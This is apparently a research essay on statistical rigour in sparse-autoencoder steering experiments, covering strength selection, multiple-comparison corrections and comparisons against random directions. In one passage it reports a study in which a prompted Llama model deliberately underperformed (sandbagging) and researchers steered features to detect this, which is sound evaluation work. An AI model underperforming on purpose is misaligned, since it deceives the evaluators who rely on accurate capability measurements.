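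Researchers who take the highest strength that passes the coherence limit choose it without looking at accuracy, so they avoid the second maximum over accuracy scores. But they now select on a noisy measurement of coherence. Suppose the limit is 10% incoherent answers, and the true rate at some strength is 13%. In a test on 100 answers, that strength passes if no more than ten are incoherent, which happens 23% of the time. If each of the 500 features has such a strength, about 117 of them will pass there. Those 117 will show 8.7% incoherence on average, more than 4 points below the true rate. This is the same selection bias as before, but here it makes steering look safer than it is rather than more effective.

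Lowering the limit to seven incoherent answers out of 100 cuts the chance of passing a strength that makes 13% of answers incoherent to about 4%. Testing 1,000 answers with the original 10% limit cuts it to about 0.2%. Generating fresh answers at the chosen strength would also show its true rate of incoherence, which matters because capability limits that held on one set of questions have failed on another.

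The coherence test should not use the same answers as the accuracy score. An incoherent answer is usually wrong, so a run that happens to contain few of them stays within the limit more easily and also scores higher on accuracy. Using the same answers for both would bring back some of the bias that the rule was meant to avoid.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the steering strength that gives a target level of coherence, instead of requiring a minimum score. The search starts with strengths from 0 to 10, tests the middle, keeps the half that should contain the target, and repeats until the range is narrower than 0.01. It then interpolates between the nearest results above and below the target. This lets researchers compare methods at the same estimated coherence. However, the search assumes that coherence falls steadily as strength rises, and one inaccurate measurement can make it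 keep the wrong half.

Researchers sometimes choose the steering strength with the best score, subject to a limit. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) passed over the best-scoring strength in some settings because it did worse in checks for side effects.

### Sign and layer

Steering can push along a feature's direction or against it. With one strength and the same noise in both directions, testing both raises the number of comparisons from 500 to at most 1,000, and the best score among useless features from +6.8 to at most +7.2. Ten strengths in each direction give 10,000 combinations of feature and signed strength, and the best score among useless features can reach +8.6.

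A feature's label is an unreliable guide to whether amplifying the feature will raise or lower a measured outcome. In Anthropic's study, amplifying a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% between strengths of −5 and 5. Anyone who relied on the label and expected amplification to reduce bias would have chosen the wrong sign for the steering strength.

The right sign can also differ between models. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user states, by steering with vectors for roles such as "skeptic" and "judge". They tested four strengths in each direction. Steering towards "scientist" or "contrarian" reduced sycophancy in a Gemma model, but in a Qwen model it was steering away from these roles that reduced it. They chose the sign and strength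 on a separate set of questions because choosing them on the test data "would inflate the results".

Choosing a layer is a third search. An SAE feature belongs to one layer, so trying more layers means screening more features. Other steering vectors can be added at many layers, and each layer tried adds another set of scores to choose from. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) tested layers 8 to 25 at many strengths and plotted, for each strength, the highest validation accuracy at any layer. Each point on that curve is the best of 18 scores. If the scores were as noisy as those in the imaginary screen and their errors were independent, a useless vector would appear to add about 4 points at every strength. The curve can still help to locate a good range of strengths, but it overstates how much steering improves accuracy.

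A large effect can survive all these choices. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared vectors built from activations at different places in the text. It used only validation questions to choose the layer to take the vector from, the layer to steer and the strength, and repeated this for five random splits. On separate test questions, the better sources beat the baseline by 20 to 41 percentage points in steering success, which is several times larger than the bias in the imaginary screen.

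### What real response curves look like

Anthropic's 2024 study, an early example of a sweep over many strengths, used an arbitrarily chosen range from −20 to 20. The researchers called the part where accuracy held up, from −5 to 5, the "sweet spot" and were surprised that it was the same for all 29 features. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) reports a similar range for a test of medical knowledge. When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the model added a remark about women in nursing at strength 5, but at strength 12, outside that range, it ignored the sentence and talked about women in elementary teaching.

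The researchers then measured social bias only within the shared range. This is a kind of limit rule that draws on 29 curves at once, so a lucky result for one feature matters less than it would if every feature had its own limit. But a shared range may not suit other features or models.

How a response changes with steering strength also depends on what researchers measure. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) steered models towards various personas at strengths from 1 to 20. Expression of the persona peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. In *AxBench*, the score for following instructions also fell steadily, but the presence of the target concept peaked only when earlier layers were steered. When later layers were steered, it mostly kept rising.

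Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain some of these shapes with a simplified model of next-word prediction, which they checked against 11 language models. The probability of the target concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve, while the probability of most individual words rises and then falls. Steering in either direction makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and for small strengths this damage grows with the square of the strength. At very large strengths the output stops depending on the prompt, which would leave accuracy on a balanced multiple-choice test near chance. The strength at which a given word's probability peaks also differs between prompts, so no single strength is best for every question. Some effects change in kind as strength grows, which a single curve of scores can hide.

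In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful data on choosing strengths. They selected SAE features associated with harmful requests and, after a further check, kept those that affected the model's output. They steered each one at strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 on 100 prompts. For each feature, they recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 points.

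| Model | Layer | Features | Never reached 10 points | Median strength for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 100 | 12% | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 100 | 27% | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 75 | 2.7% | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 100 | 46% | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 300 | 0% | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 300 | 0% | 5 |

Of the 100 features in the first row, 23 first reached the threshold at strength 2, another 39 at 3, and another 25 at 5. If features that reach the threshold stay above it at higher strengths, screening only at strength 2 would find 23 of the 100, compared with 62 at strength 3 and 87 at strength 5.

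The main sweep used only positive strengths, so it could miss features that respond to negative ones. At layer 36, many of the features that never reached the threshold changed the refusal rate when steered at −20. The share of features that never responded also depends on the threshold. With a larger SAE for the 2B model, it rose from 3% at a 5-point threshold to 30% at a 20-point threshold.

If steering flips 10% of answers, the standard error on 100 prompts is 3.2 points, so a useless feature would seldom reach 10 points by chance. But strong steering flips more answers, which raises the standard error, and it also made the measurements less reliable. At layer 20, Khan and colleagues removed about 24% of results as degenerate before computing refusal rates. This leaves fewer answers, and unless they removed the same prompts from the unsteered run, the steered and unsteered rates cover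 different sets of prompts.

The keyword-based scorer missed 42.5% of refusals, mainly those without a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so some features probably responded at lower strengths than the table shows. At strengths of 10 and 20, the scorer agreed with an independent judge on only 60% and 50% of answers. The curves are therefore least reliable at high strengths, where researchers would need to set a limit.

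## Controlling false positives across hundreds of features

Suppose that one feature in the imaginary screen, steered at a single fixed strength, fixes 16 answers and breaks 4, for a score of +6 points. If steering with it had no effect on accuracy, each of the 20 flips would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 16 or more fixes would be

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1)/2²⁰ = 6,196/1,048,576 ≈ 0.006

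where the five numbers count the ways of getting 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 fixes. This calculation is the exact one-sided *sign test*, and 0.006 is the feature's *p-value*, the probability that a feature with no effect would do at least this well. The 180 answers that stayed the same play no part in it.

A p-value of 0.006 would be good evidence for a feature chosen in advance. But a screen of 500 useless features that each flip 20 answers would produce, on average, about three with a p-value that low (500 × 0.006 = 3). Even more would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. With 20 flips, a feature needs at least 15 fixes to pass (p = 0.021), and about ten of the 500 would do so by chance.

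### Two error rates

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive across all tests. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) calculate in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive when there are no real effects. With 500 such tests, a false positive is practically certain.

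The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the features declared effective, counting the share as zero when there are none. An FDR of 10% corresponds to two false positives in a list of 20, but it is an average over repeats of the screen, so a particular list of 20 may contain none or six. If no feature works, every declared feature is a false positive, and the share is 100% whenever the list isn't empty. The FDR then equals the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive.

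### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg on ten features

The table shows a small screen of ten features, each of which flips 20 answers. The last three columns give the highest p-value that each method allows at each rank, with both error rates set at 5%.

| Rank | Fixes / breaks | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 / 2 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
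| 2 | 17 / 3 | 0.0013 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 16 / 4 | 0.0059 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 15 / 5 | 0.0207 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 15 / 5 | 0.0207 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 13 / 7 | 0.132 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 12 / 8 | 0.252 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 11 / 9 | 0.412 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 10 / 10 | 0.588 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 8 / 12 | 0.868 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

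*Bonferroni* divides the error rate by the number of tests, M, and applies the resulting limit, 0.05/10 = 0.005, to every feature. Two features pass. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, give a short proof that this keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 0.05. If M₀ of the features are useless, each has a probability of at most 0.05/M of passing. The probability that any of them passes is no more than the sum, M₀ × 0.05/M, which is at most 0.05. The proof does not require the tests to be independent, although Gelman and colleagues write that the method implicitly assumes they are.

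*Holm* tests the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the limit at each step. The smallest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and the procedure stops at the first failure. The third feature passes, since 0.0059 is below 0.0063, and the fourth fails. Holm keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. When the procedure first reaches a useless feature, it has passed only features that work, so all M₀ useless features remain and the limit is at most 0.05/M₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of them to have a p-value below 0.05/M₀, which has a probability of at most 5%. Holm never finds fewer features than Bonferroni, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni.

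*Benjamini–Hochberg* controls the FDR instead. If all M features were useless, about M·p of them would have a p-value of p or less. Dividing M·p by k, the number of features observed with p-values that low, estimates the share of false positives among those k. The procedure keeps the longest list whose estimated share is within the target. At rank 5, the estimate is 10 × 0.0207/5, or 4.1%, and at rank 6 it is 22%, so five features pass. The fourth feature passes even though its p-value is slightly above its own limit, because the list of five qualifies.

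### The price over 500 features

With 500 features, the Bonferroni threshold for the p-value is 0.0001. On a normal curve, that is 3.72 standard errors, so a feature needs a score of about +8.3 points on 200 questions. In the exact sign test, a feature with 20 flips needs at least 19 fixes and at most one break, so the feature with 16 fixes falls well short.

With 200 questions, a feature that truly adds 4 points would pass the +8.3 threshold only about 3% of the time, and if it did, its measured effect would be at least twice its true effect. To give it an 80% chance of passing, researchers would need about 1,300 questions, compared with about 380 if it were the only feature they tested.

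Holm hardly helps at this scale. After ten features have passed, its limit has risen from 0.000100 to 0.000102.

Benjamini–Hochberg can find many more working features than Bonferroni, but only if many features work. Suppose 50 of the 500 each add 6 points. Bonferroni would find about seven of them. Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% target would find about 29, along with three useless features. If only five features worked, either method would find about one. The difference arises because whether Benjamini–Hochberg keeps a feature depends on how many others did as well. With a 5% target, it would keep the feature with 16 fixes only if at least 60 of the 500 features did as well, so that the three expected by luck made up no more than 5% of the list.

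Searching over strengths makes every limit stricter. Bonferroni over all 5,000 combinations of feature and strength requires an effect of about +9.5 points. For Benjamini–Hochberg, researchers can multiply each feature's smallest p-value by ten, the number of strengths, and apply the procedure to the 500 results.

### Dependence between features

Bonferroni and Holm are valid under any correlation between the features' errors, but positive correlation makes them stricter than necessary. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of useless features, the Bonferroni limit gives a family-wise error rate of about 1.9% instead of 5%. A limit of about +7.6 points would keep the rate at 5%, and a permutation test on the highest score can estimate that limit.

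The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and certain forms of positive dependence, but not every form of dependence. As with two strengths of one feature, two features that share an unsteered run never flip the same question in opposite directions, so the error of a useless feature is never negatively correlated with the error of any other feature. If the scores are jointly normal, this is enough for the guarantee to hold for one-sided tests. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any dependence by dividing every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/500, or about 6.8.

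Positive dependence also makes false positives cluster. In repeated screens of 500 independent, useless features, about 95% of screens would contain at least one feature that does as well as 16 fixes and 4 breaks. With a correlation of 0.5, only about 31% would, but those screens would contain nine or ten such features on average. The FDR can therefore be on target even when most lists contain no false positives and a few are mostly false.

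### What a corrected p-value tests

These methods work the same way regardless of what is being tested. In published work on SAE features, the p-values often come from tests of association rather than tests of the effect of steering.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small, an old 124-million-parameter model, on 300 sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They compared how active each of 24,576 features was on the 61 failures and the 239 successes. They corrected for multiple comparisons with Holm rather than Benjamini–Hochberg because a person would later interpret every significant feature. After the correction, 146 features were significant.

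The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only on the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", and the model failed 93% of those. Removing the feature did not improve accuracy on these prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one answer. With four other random sets of prompts, a different feature ranked first each time. On the 255 prompts without keys, only five features passed, although so few failures remained that real differences would also have been harder to detect. The Holm correction made chance an unlikely explanation for the 146 associations, but it could not show that any of these features caused the failures.

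### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a different way of controlling the FDR, called *Model-X knockoffs*, which needs no p-values. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature's activations. The method has four steps:

1. Generate a knockoff for every feature, without looking at the labels, so that swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves all the statistical relationships among the columns unchanged.
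2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the features and the knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, compute W, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Find the smallest cut-off t at which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t)/(number with W ≥ t) is no more than the target FDR, and keep the features with W ≥ t.

If a feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative, as in the sign test. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many such features have W above t.

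Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 features, and the study tested the 512 with the highest average activation. With a target FDR of 10%, the method selected 129 of them. If the cut-off was t, the rule in step 4 implies that at most 11 features had a W of −t or lower.

The set of associations is substantial, but the paper's conclusions go further than its method supports. The labels describe the reviews, not the model's output, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that association doesn't imply causal importance. To test how much such a selection helps with steering, Guo and colleagues selected features with another measure of association, corrected by Benjamini–Hochberg, and steered them on separate prompts. The feature with the strongest association also had the largest steering effect in only three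 of 28 comparisons across four models.

The guarantee also depends on how closely the knockoffs match the features' joint distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with the same correlations as the features, and acknowledges this approximation in the abstract but claims in the introduction to make no assumption of normality. One of the top ten selected features was active on only 5% of sentences, and a normal distribution can't reproduce a column that is 95% zeros. When a feature and its knockoff are distinguishable, an irrelevant feature may not have an even chance of beating its knockoff, and the true FDR could be higher or lower than 10%.

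Choosing the 512 features by activation does not bias the test, because it ignores the labels. But the test does not cover the other 32,256 features, and a selected feature may only be correlated with one of those. A feature can also miss the cut-off because its signal is weak, so the result does not establish the paper's conclusion that 75% of the 512 carry no relevant signal. The paper also reports that the selected features' average W is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, and treats a ratio of two to three as the usual threshold for a meaningful result. Selecting the top quarter of normally distributed noise would already give a ratio of about 2.

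Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* uses a method closer to a steering screen. It removes each feature and measures the effect as an *e-value*, a score that averages at most 1 if the feature has no effect, and so reaches 20 no more than one time in 20. A version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values controls the false discovery rate however the tests depend on one another, and researchers can keep adding data and stop whenever they like. On GPT-2 small and the same kind of name-completion task, the procedure found six features among 89 candidates with a 5% target. Each of the six needed an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297.

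Knockoffs drawn from a normal distribution found no features on the same data. This is weaker evidence against knockoffs than it looks, because removal and association are different tests. The rule in step 4 also can't select a short list. With a 5% target, the fraction is too high whenever fewer than 20 features qualify, so the method returns either at least 20 features or none.

### The case against correcting

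Some statisticians and epidemiologists think researchers should not make these corrections at all. The best-known statement of this view is Rothman (1990), *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. Rothman argues that correction presupposes a "universal null hypothesis", in which chance is the default explanation for everything observed, whereas science presupposes that nature follows regular laws. He also argues that correction makes researchers miss real effects, and that they should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong.

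The premise about the universal null is mathematically wrong because, as Frane points out in reply to Rothman, Bonferroni controls the family-wise error rate even when only some of the null hypotheses are true. The proof above holds however many features work. Researchers also do not have to assume that chance explains most of a screen's results, because they can estimate the spread of true effects from the scores.

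Rothman is right that correction hides real effects. With correction, the screen misses a 4-point gain 97% of the time, so it is a poor way to find features with effects of that size.

Whether to follow up weak leads depends on how much work that takes. Pawitan and Sjölander describe how geneticists spent roughly two decades, until the early 2000s, testing genes they had picked as plausible causes of disease, and replicated few of the findings. When it became possible to test a million DNA variants at once, the field settled on a p-value threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction for a million tests. Following up a feature takes far less work. Steering with ten features at one strength each on 1,000 new questions takes 10,000 answers, or 1% of what the imaginary screen used. Rothman's advice is therefore sound for a shortlist, provided the follow-up happens.

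Gelman and colleagues object for a different reason. They doubt that any true effect is exactly zero, so they see little point in guarding against false positives. They worry more about getting an effect's sign or size wrong. They recommend a hierarchical model, which shrinks every estimate much as the empirical Bayes correction does.

They tested this on simulated data modelled on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, where the differences between schools were small compared with the noise. Without correction, 7% of comparisons between schools were statistically significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With the hierarchical model, 0.5% were significant and 89% of those had the right sign. At least one significant difference appeared in 47% of the simulated studies without the model and 5% with it.

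The formula behind this shows how it differs from Bonferroni. Shrinkage reduces both the estimate and its uncertainty, but it reduces the estimate more. The ratio of the two falls by a factor of

1/√(1 + σ²/τ²)

where σ is the noise in a score and τ the spread of true effects. Suppose researchers want a 95% probability that a feature's effect is positive. If τ is 1 point, the feature needs a score of about +9.0, which is stricter than Bonferroni. If τ is 3 points, about +4.6 is enough. Bonferroni requires +8.3 in both cases, because it ignores what the other 499 scores reveal about how common real effects are.

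*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) gives an example in which a hierarchical model shrank every estimate to zero when there were no true effects, and kept four clearly visible when there were five. A hierarchical model therefore seems the better tool for screening hundreds of features, unless most have no effect and a few have large ones. In that case, shrinkage that assumes the effects follow a bell curve can fail badly.

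Gelman and colleagues make an exception for such cases, saying that methods for controlling the FDR may suit genetics, where a few real effects are mixed with a vast number of zeros. They also discuss a study in which very attractive parents had more daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. They count 20 comparisons that the researcher could have made, which gives a Bonferroni limit of 0.0025, and accept that correction is reasonable there because true differences in sex ratio are tiny. A screen of SAE features for their effect on accuracy is probably more like these examples than like the eight schools.

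### Shortlists and published claims

The relative harm of false positives and missed features depends on the stage of the work. A useless feature on a shortlist wastes some computing time, but a useful feature left off may never be tested again, so a shortlist should be generous. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, by Goeman and Solari (2012), describes a method that lets researchers pick whichever results interest them after seeing the data. The method gives a lower bound on how many of the chosen effects are real, and the bound holds however they chose. Pawitan and Sjölander apply it to a cancer drug trial with ten measured outcomes. None is significant after Bonferroni correction, but the method shows with 95% confidence that the drug affects at least one of the top three.

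A rougher version multiplies the number of features by the p-value cutoff to estimate how many would pass by luck. If ten of 500 features have p-values of 0.006 or less, luck would account for about three, which leaves about seven real ones. A list that is about 30% false would not meet a 10% Benjamini–Hochberg target, but it is still good enough to test again.

When a paper claims that a particular feature raises accuracy, readers may build on that claim without repeating the test. For such claims, a false positive is worse than a missed effect, so the family-wise error rate is the right one to control. The family should include every feature, layer and strength that could have produced the headline result. Pawitan and Sjölander note that researchers could otherwise avoid any correction by splitting their results into separate papers.

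Researchers can also reduce the number of tests by committing to a hypothesis in advance. In the drug trial, the best outcome had a p-value of 0.007, above the Bonferroni limit of 0.005 for ten outcomes. It would have needed no correction if the researchers had named it as their main outcome beforehand. In a feature screen, researchers can shortlist ten features and test them on 1,000 new questions, each at a strength fixed beforehand. Each feature then needs a score of only about +2.6 points to pass Bonferroni, instead of +8.3.

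When such a follow-up isn't possible, researchers can at least report the results that survive correction separately from those that don't. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, ran 60 tests of how different edits to a prompt relate to accuracy. Eleven had p-values below 0.05, compared with about three expected by chance alone, and two of them survived Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Gong and Wen present those two as confirmed associations and the other nine as hypotheses to test later.

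## Choosing the comparison: no steering, random directions or shuffled labels

Every test so far has compared a steered model with the same model without steering. A feature can pass that test for reasons unrelated to its meaning. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes a small experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, which answered 58.6% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 15.6% when the prompt told it to do badly. The experimenters steered the underperforming model with 15 SAE features, each at two strengths in both directions. Five concerned deception or testing, five concerned expertise, and five were chosen to be irrelevant. An irrelevant feature, labelled "Random selection probability word problems", produced the largest improvement, recovering 26.3% of the lost accuracy, or about 11 points. A feature about misrepresenting one's true capability recovered 24.7%, and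 one for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%.

A gain of 11 points on 1,000 questions is far too large to be chance. But an instruction to do badly may be so fragile that almost any disturbance weakens it, in which case the features' meanings did not matter. "No effect" can therefore mean at least three things in a feature screen:

- Steering with the feature leaves accuracy where it was in the unsteered model.
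- Steering with the feature changes accuracy no more than an equally large push in a random direction.
- Steering with the feature changes accuracy no more than a direction that the same method produces from meaningless labels.

Comparing with the unsteered model is enough if the goal is only a more accurate model, but a claim that the gain comes from what a feature represents needs a stricter comparison. Each null hypothesis has its own *null distribution*, the spread of scores that would arise if that hypothesis were true.

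### Swapping steered and unsteered answers

For the comparison with the unsteered model, researchers can build the null distribution from answers they already have. If steering has no effect on accuracy, a fix is as likely as a break, so swapping the steered and unsteered outcomes on a question gives a result that was just as likely to occur. The Westfall–Young procedure, named after two statisticians, applies this idea to the highest score in the whole table:

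1. Toss a coin for each of the 200 questions. On heads, swap the steered and unsteered outcomes for that question in all 5,000 cells, so that every fix becomes a break and every break a fix.
2. Recompute every cell's score, divide it by the cell's standard error, and record the highest result.
3. Repeat with new coin tosses, say 10,000 times.
4. Declare a cell effective if its real score, divided by its standard error, exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

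The cells that flip the most answers have the noisiest scores as a result, so without the division they would produce most of the maxima and set the limit for all the other cells.

Each question's coin flip must apply to all features and strengths, so that cells with correlated errors stay correlated. If 40 cells break the same borderline question, for example, the swap turns all 40 breaks into fixes together. As Hemerik explains in *Multiple Testing* (2026), permuting all the tests at once preserves their dependence and allows a less strict limit than Bonferroni's. The procedure also accounts for a lucky or unlucky unsteered run, because every cell shares that run and its error is part of the correlation.

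The improvement over Bonferroni can be modest. At one fixed strength and a correlation of 0.5 between features, the limit is about +7.6 points, and a feature that truly adds 4 points would pass about 5% of the time, instead of 3% with Bonferroni. If features are independent and only the ten strengths of each feature are correlated, at 0.8, the limit for the full table is about +9.3 points, compared with +9.5 for Bonferroni. But the swaps take very little computing time and require no new model runs, so even a small improvement makes them worthwhile.

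*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) compares this limit with the one an "oracle" would set if it knew the true distribution of the best result among the useless features. Under certain assumptions, the two limits agree as the number of tests grows. The limit also holds when some features work, because the highest score in a swapped table is never lower than the highest score among the useless features in that table.

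In a feature screen, the symmetry holds for any single cell but only approximately for all the cells together, because they share one unsteered run. On a question the model nearly always gets right, the unsteered answer will occasionally be wrong, and steering will then appear to fix the question in almost every cell. It is much rarer for steering to appear to break a question in almost every cell. The swapped tables still have the right variances and correlations, which largely determine the maximum when there are many questions. This approximation is less accurate when each cell has only a few flips.

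### The dead salmon and the randomised network

A well-known warning about uncorrected tests comes from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many spots in its brain without correcting for multiple comparisons, and reported that some of them predicted the emotional situations.

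*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, but with random weights, so the model had learned nothing. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, the paper measures how the main directions of variation in each layer's activations correlated with whether a review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment of unseen reviews better than chance.

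The experiment deliberately used no correction for multiple comparisons, and according to the paper, the individual correlations would probably not survive Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg. The paper calls this the easy case. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than the effect in a randomised network, so no such correction will remove it.

In a second experiment, with 1,000 sentences, classifiers fitted to each layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing. But none did distinguishably better than classifiers fitted to 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Random layers still pass on information about which words a sentence contains, and those words reveal the sentiment. The classifiers' success was therefore not evidence that BERT had learned to compute sentiment.

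The same kind of comparison can also confirm a finding. In the model Pythia-160M, the initial representation of a place name predicted about 45% of the variation in the place's coordinates. Passing it through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers predicted clearly more than the randomised ones.

Random directions in the trained model are the nearest useful equivalent to a random-weight network as a comparison for a steering screen. They keep the model and the size of the added vector the same, so only the choice of direction differs. A network with random weights is no use here because its accuracy would stay near chance whatever researchers added to its activations.

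### Random directions need the same search

Researchers often compare the winning feature with one random direction at the winning strength. This is unfair because only the winner was selected as the best of 5,000 cells. In the imaginary screen, a winning feature with no real effect scores +7.9 on average, while a random direction with no effect averages zero. Random directions should go through the same sweep over strengths, with the same rule for keeping the best result.

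In a screen of 500 features, sweeping 500 random directions as well would double the compute, but 50 are enough for a useful test and add only 10%. Researchers can rank all 550 directions by their best score. If the features as a group did no better than random directions, the top 50 would contain four or five random ones on average, and the chance of finding none there would be about 0.7%. Because this test compares groups, it can miss a screen in which only two or three features work. It also can't show that the top-ranked feature works, since a feature would rank first 91% of the time by chance. To test a single feature, it is better to fix the steering strengths first and then compare the feature with random directions on new questions.

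The random directions also need to be equally disruptive, and equal length does not guarantee that. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measure disruption by KL divergence, which expresses how far steering moves the model's next-word probabilities. For a small push of strength c along a direction v of length one, it is approximately

KL ≈ ½ · c² · vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to a push in each direction. Two vectors of the same length can therefore disturb the model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues gave every direction, real or random, its own strength, adjusted until the divergence on a set of neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. They never looked at the behaviour they wanted to change while setting the strengths, so the search could not favour the real direction.

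### Random directions are not neutral

Steering along a random direction also affects the model, so comparing against it controls for the size of the intervention. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model while it wrote stories. Their direction came from a classifier that predicted whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning that it would change the relations between characters. Another language model then labelled the events in each finished story without knowing how the story had been steered. The table gives the change in the average share of social events, in percentage points, over 100 stories per condition. Steering strength is in multiples of the natural variation of activations along the direction.

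| Strength | Steering towards social events, minus no steering | The same, minus random direction | Steering away from social events, minus no steering | The same, minus random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +5.9 | +8.6 | −5.6 | −2.9 |
| 8 | +3.6 | +6.7 | −13.7 | −10.6 |
| 16 | +17.1 | +23.7 | −24.4 | −17.8 |
| 32 | +26.1 | +33.9 | −32.7 | −24.9 |

Steering in the random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 points at strength 16 and 7.8 at strength 32. As a result, steering towards social events looked more effective when compared with the random direction than with the unsteered model, and steering away from them looked less effective. At strength 8, steering towards social events had a significant effect compared with the random direction (p = 0.006) but not compared with the unsteered model (p = 0.15).

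A claim that steering increases social events should therefore hold in both comparisons, as it did at strengths 16 and 32. Jung and colleagues corrected for the two directions of steering at each strength, but not for testing six strengths. Multiplying the p-values at those two strengths by six would still leave them below 0.01. Their use of only one random direction is a larger weakness. Another might have raised the share of social events, and testing only one doesn't show how much the effects of random directions vary.

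Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used 50 random directions. They steered a small Qwen model against three features at once, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. The sum of the three feature vectors is longer than a single vector, so they used a strength of −500 for each feature and −1,000 for each random direction. In both conditions, the steered activations were about one and a half times as long as the originals, and the angle between the two was the same.

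The joint steering sometimes replaced the content of an answer with invented codes. One recipe for tomato soup listed its level as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)". A pattern detector found such codes in 7 of 72 outputs with joint steering (9.7%) and 6 of 2,400 with random directions (0.25%). At least three of those six were false alarms on ordinary abbreviations such as "fiscal year (FY)". The outputs came from only six prompts, so they are not independent, but the gap also appears on the recipe prompt alone, where the detector found codes in 4 of 12 outputs with joint steering and 2 of 400 with random directions.

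The size of the push clearly doesn't explain the codes. But one of the detector's two patterns matches the code in the soup recipe, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen probably wrote it after seeing those outputs. Their general detector of broken text, which looks for very short outputs and for repeated words or characters, flagged more outputs with random directions (8.5%) than with joint steering (4.2%). The comparison shows that the three features cause a particular kind of damage, but not that they cause more damage overall. The evidence from a Gemma model is stronger because it relies on the general detector. Amplifying three features broke 58.3% of answers to everyday prompts, compared with 1.7% for random directions of matched size.

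Random directions may also be too weak a comparison for SAE features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered the Qwen model against five sets of three unrelated features, with pushes of the same size. None of the 360 outputs contained the codes, but between 8.3% and 54.2% of each set's outputs were broken. Four of the five sets also reduced the variety of words in the output to between 0.30 and 0.77 of its normal level, compared with 0.65 for random directions. Some arbitrary features therefore disturb the model far more than a random direction of the same length. Comparing against unrelated features from the same dictionary, as in the sandbagging experiment, is a stricter test of whether a feature's meaning matters.

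Researchers should also run the comparison at every strength, because a feature's effect can change in kind as well as size. In the Gemma model, one feature was most active on disclaimers such as "as a large language model". Without steering, 97% of answers to introspective questions contained a disclaimer and 6% were written mostly as "we". At a strength of −200, disclaimers fell to 61% and every answer used "we", while the text stayed as varied as normal. Someone counting only disclaimers would conclude that this steering suppresses them and miss the switch to "we".

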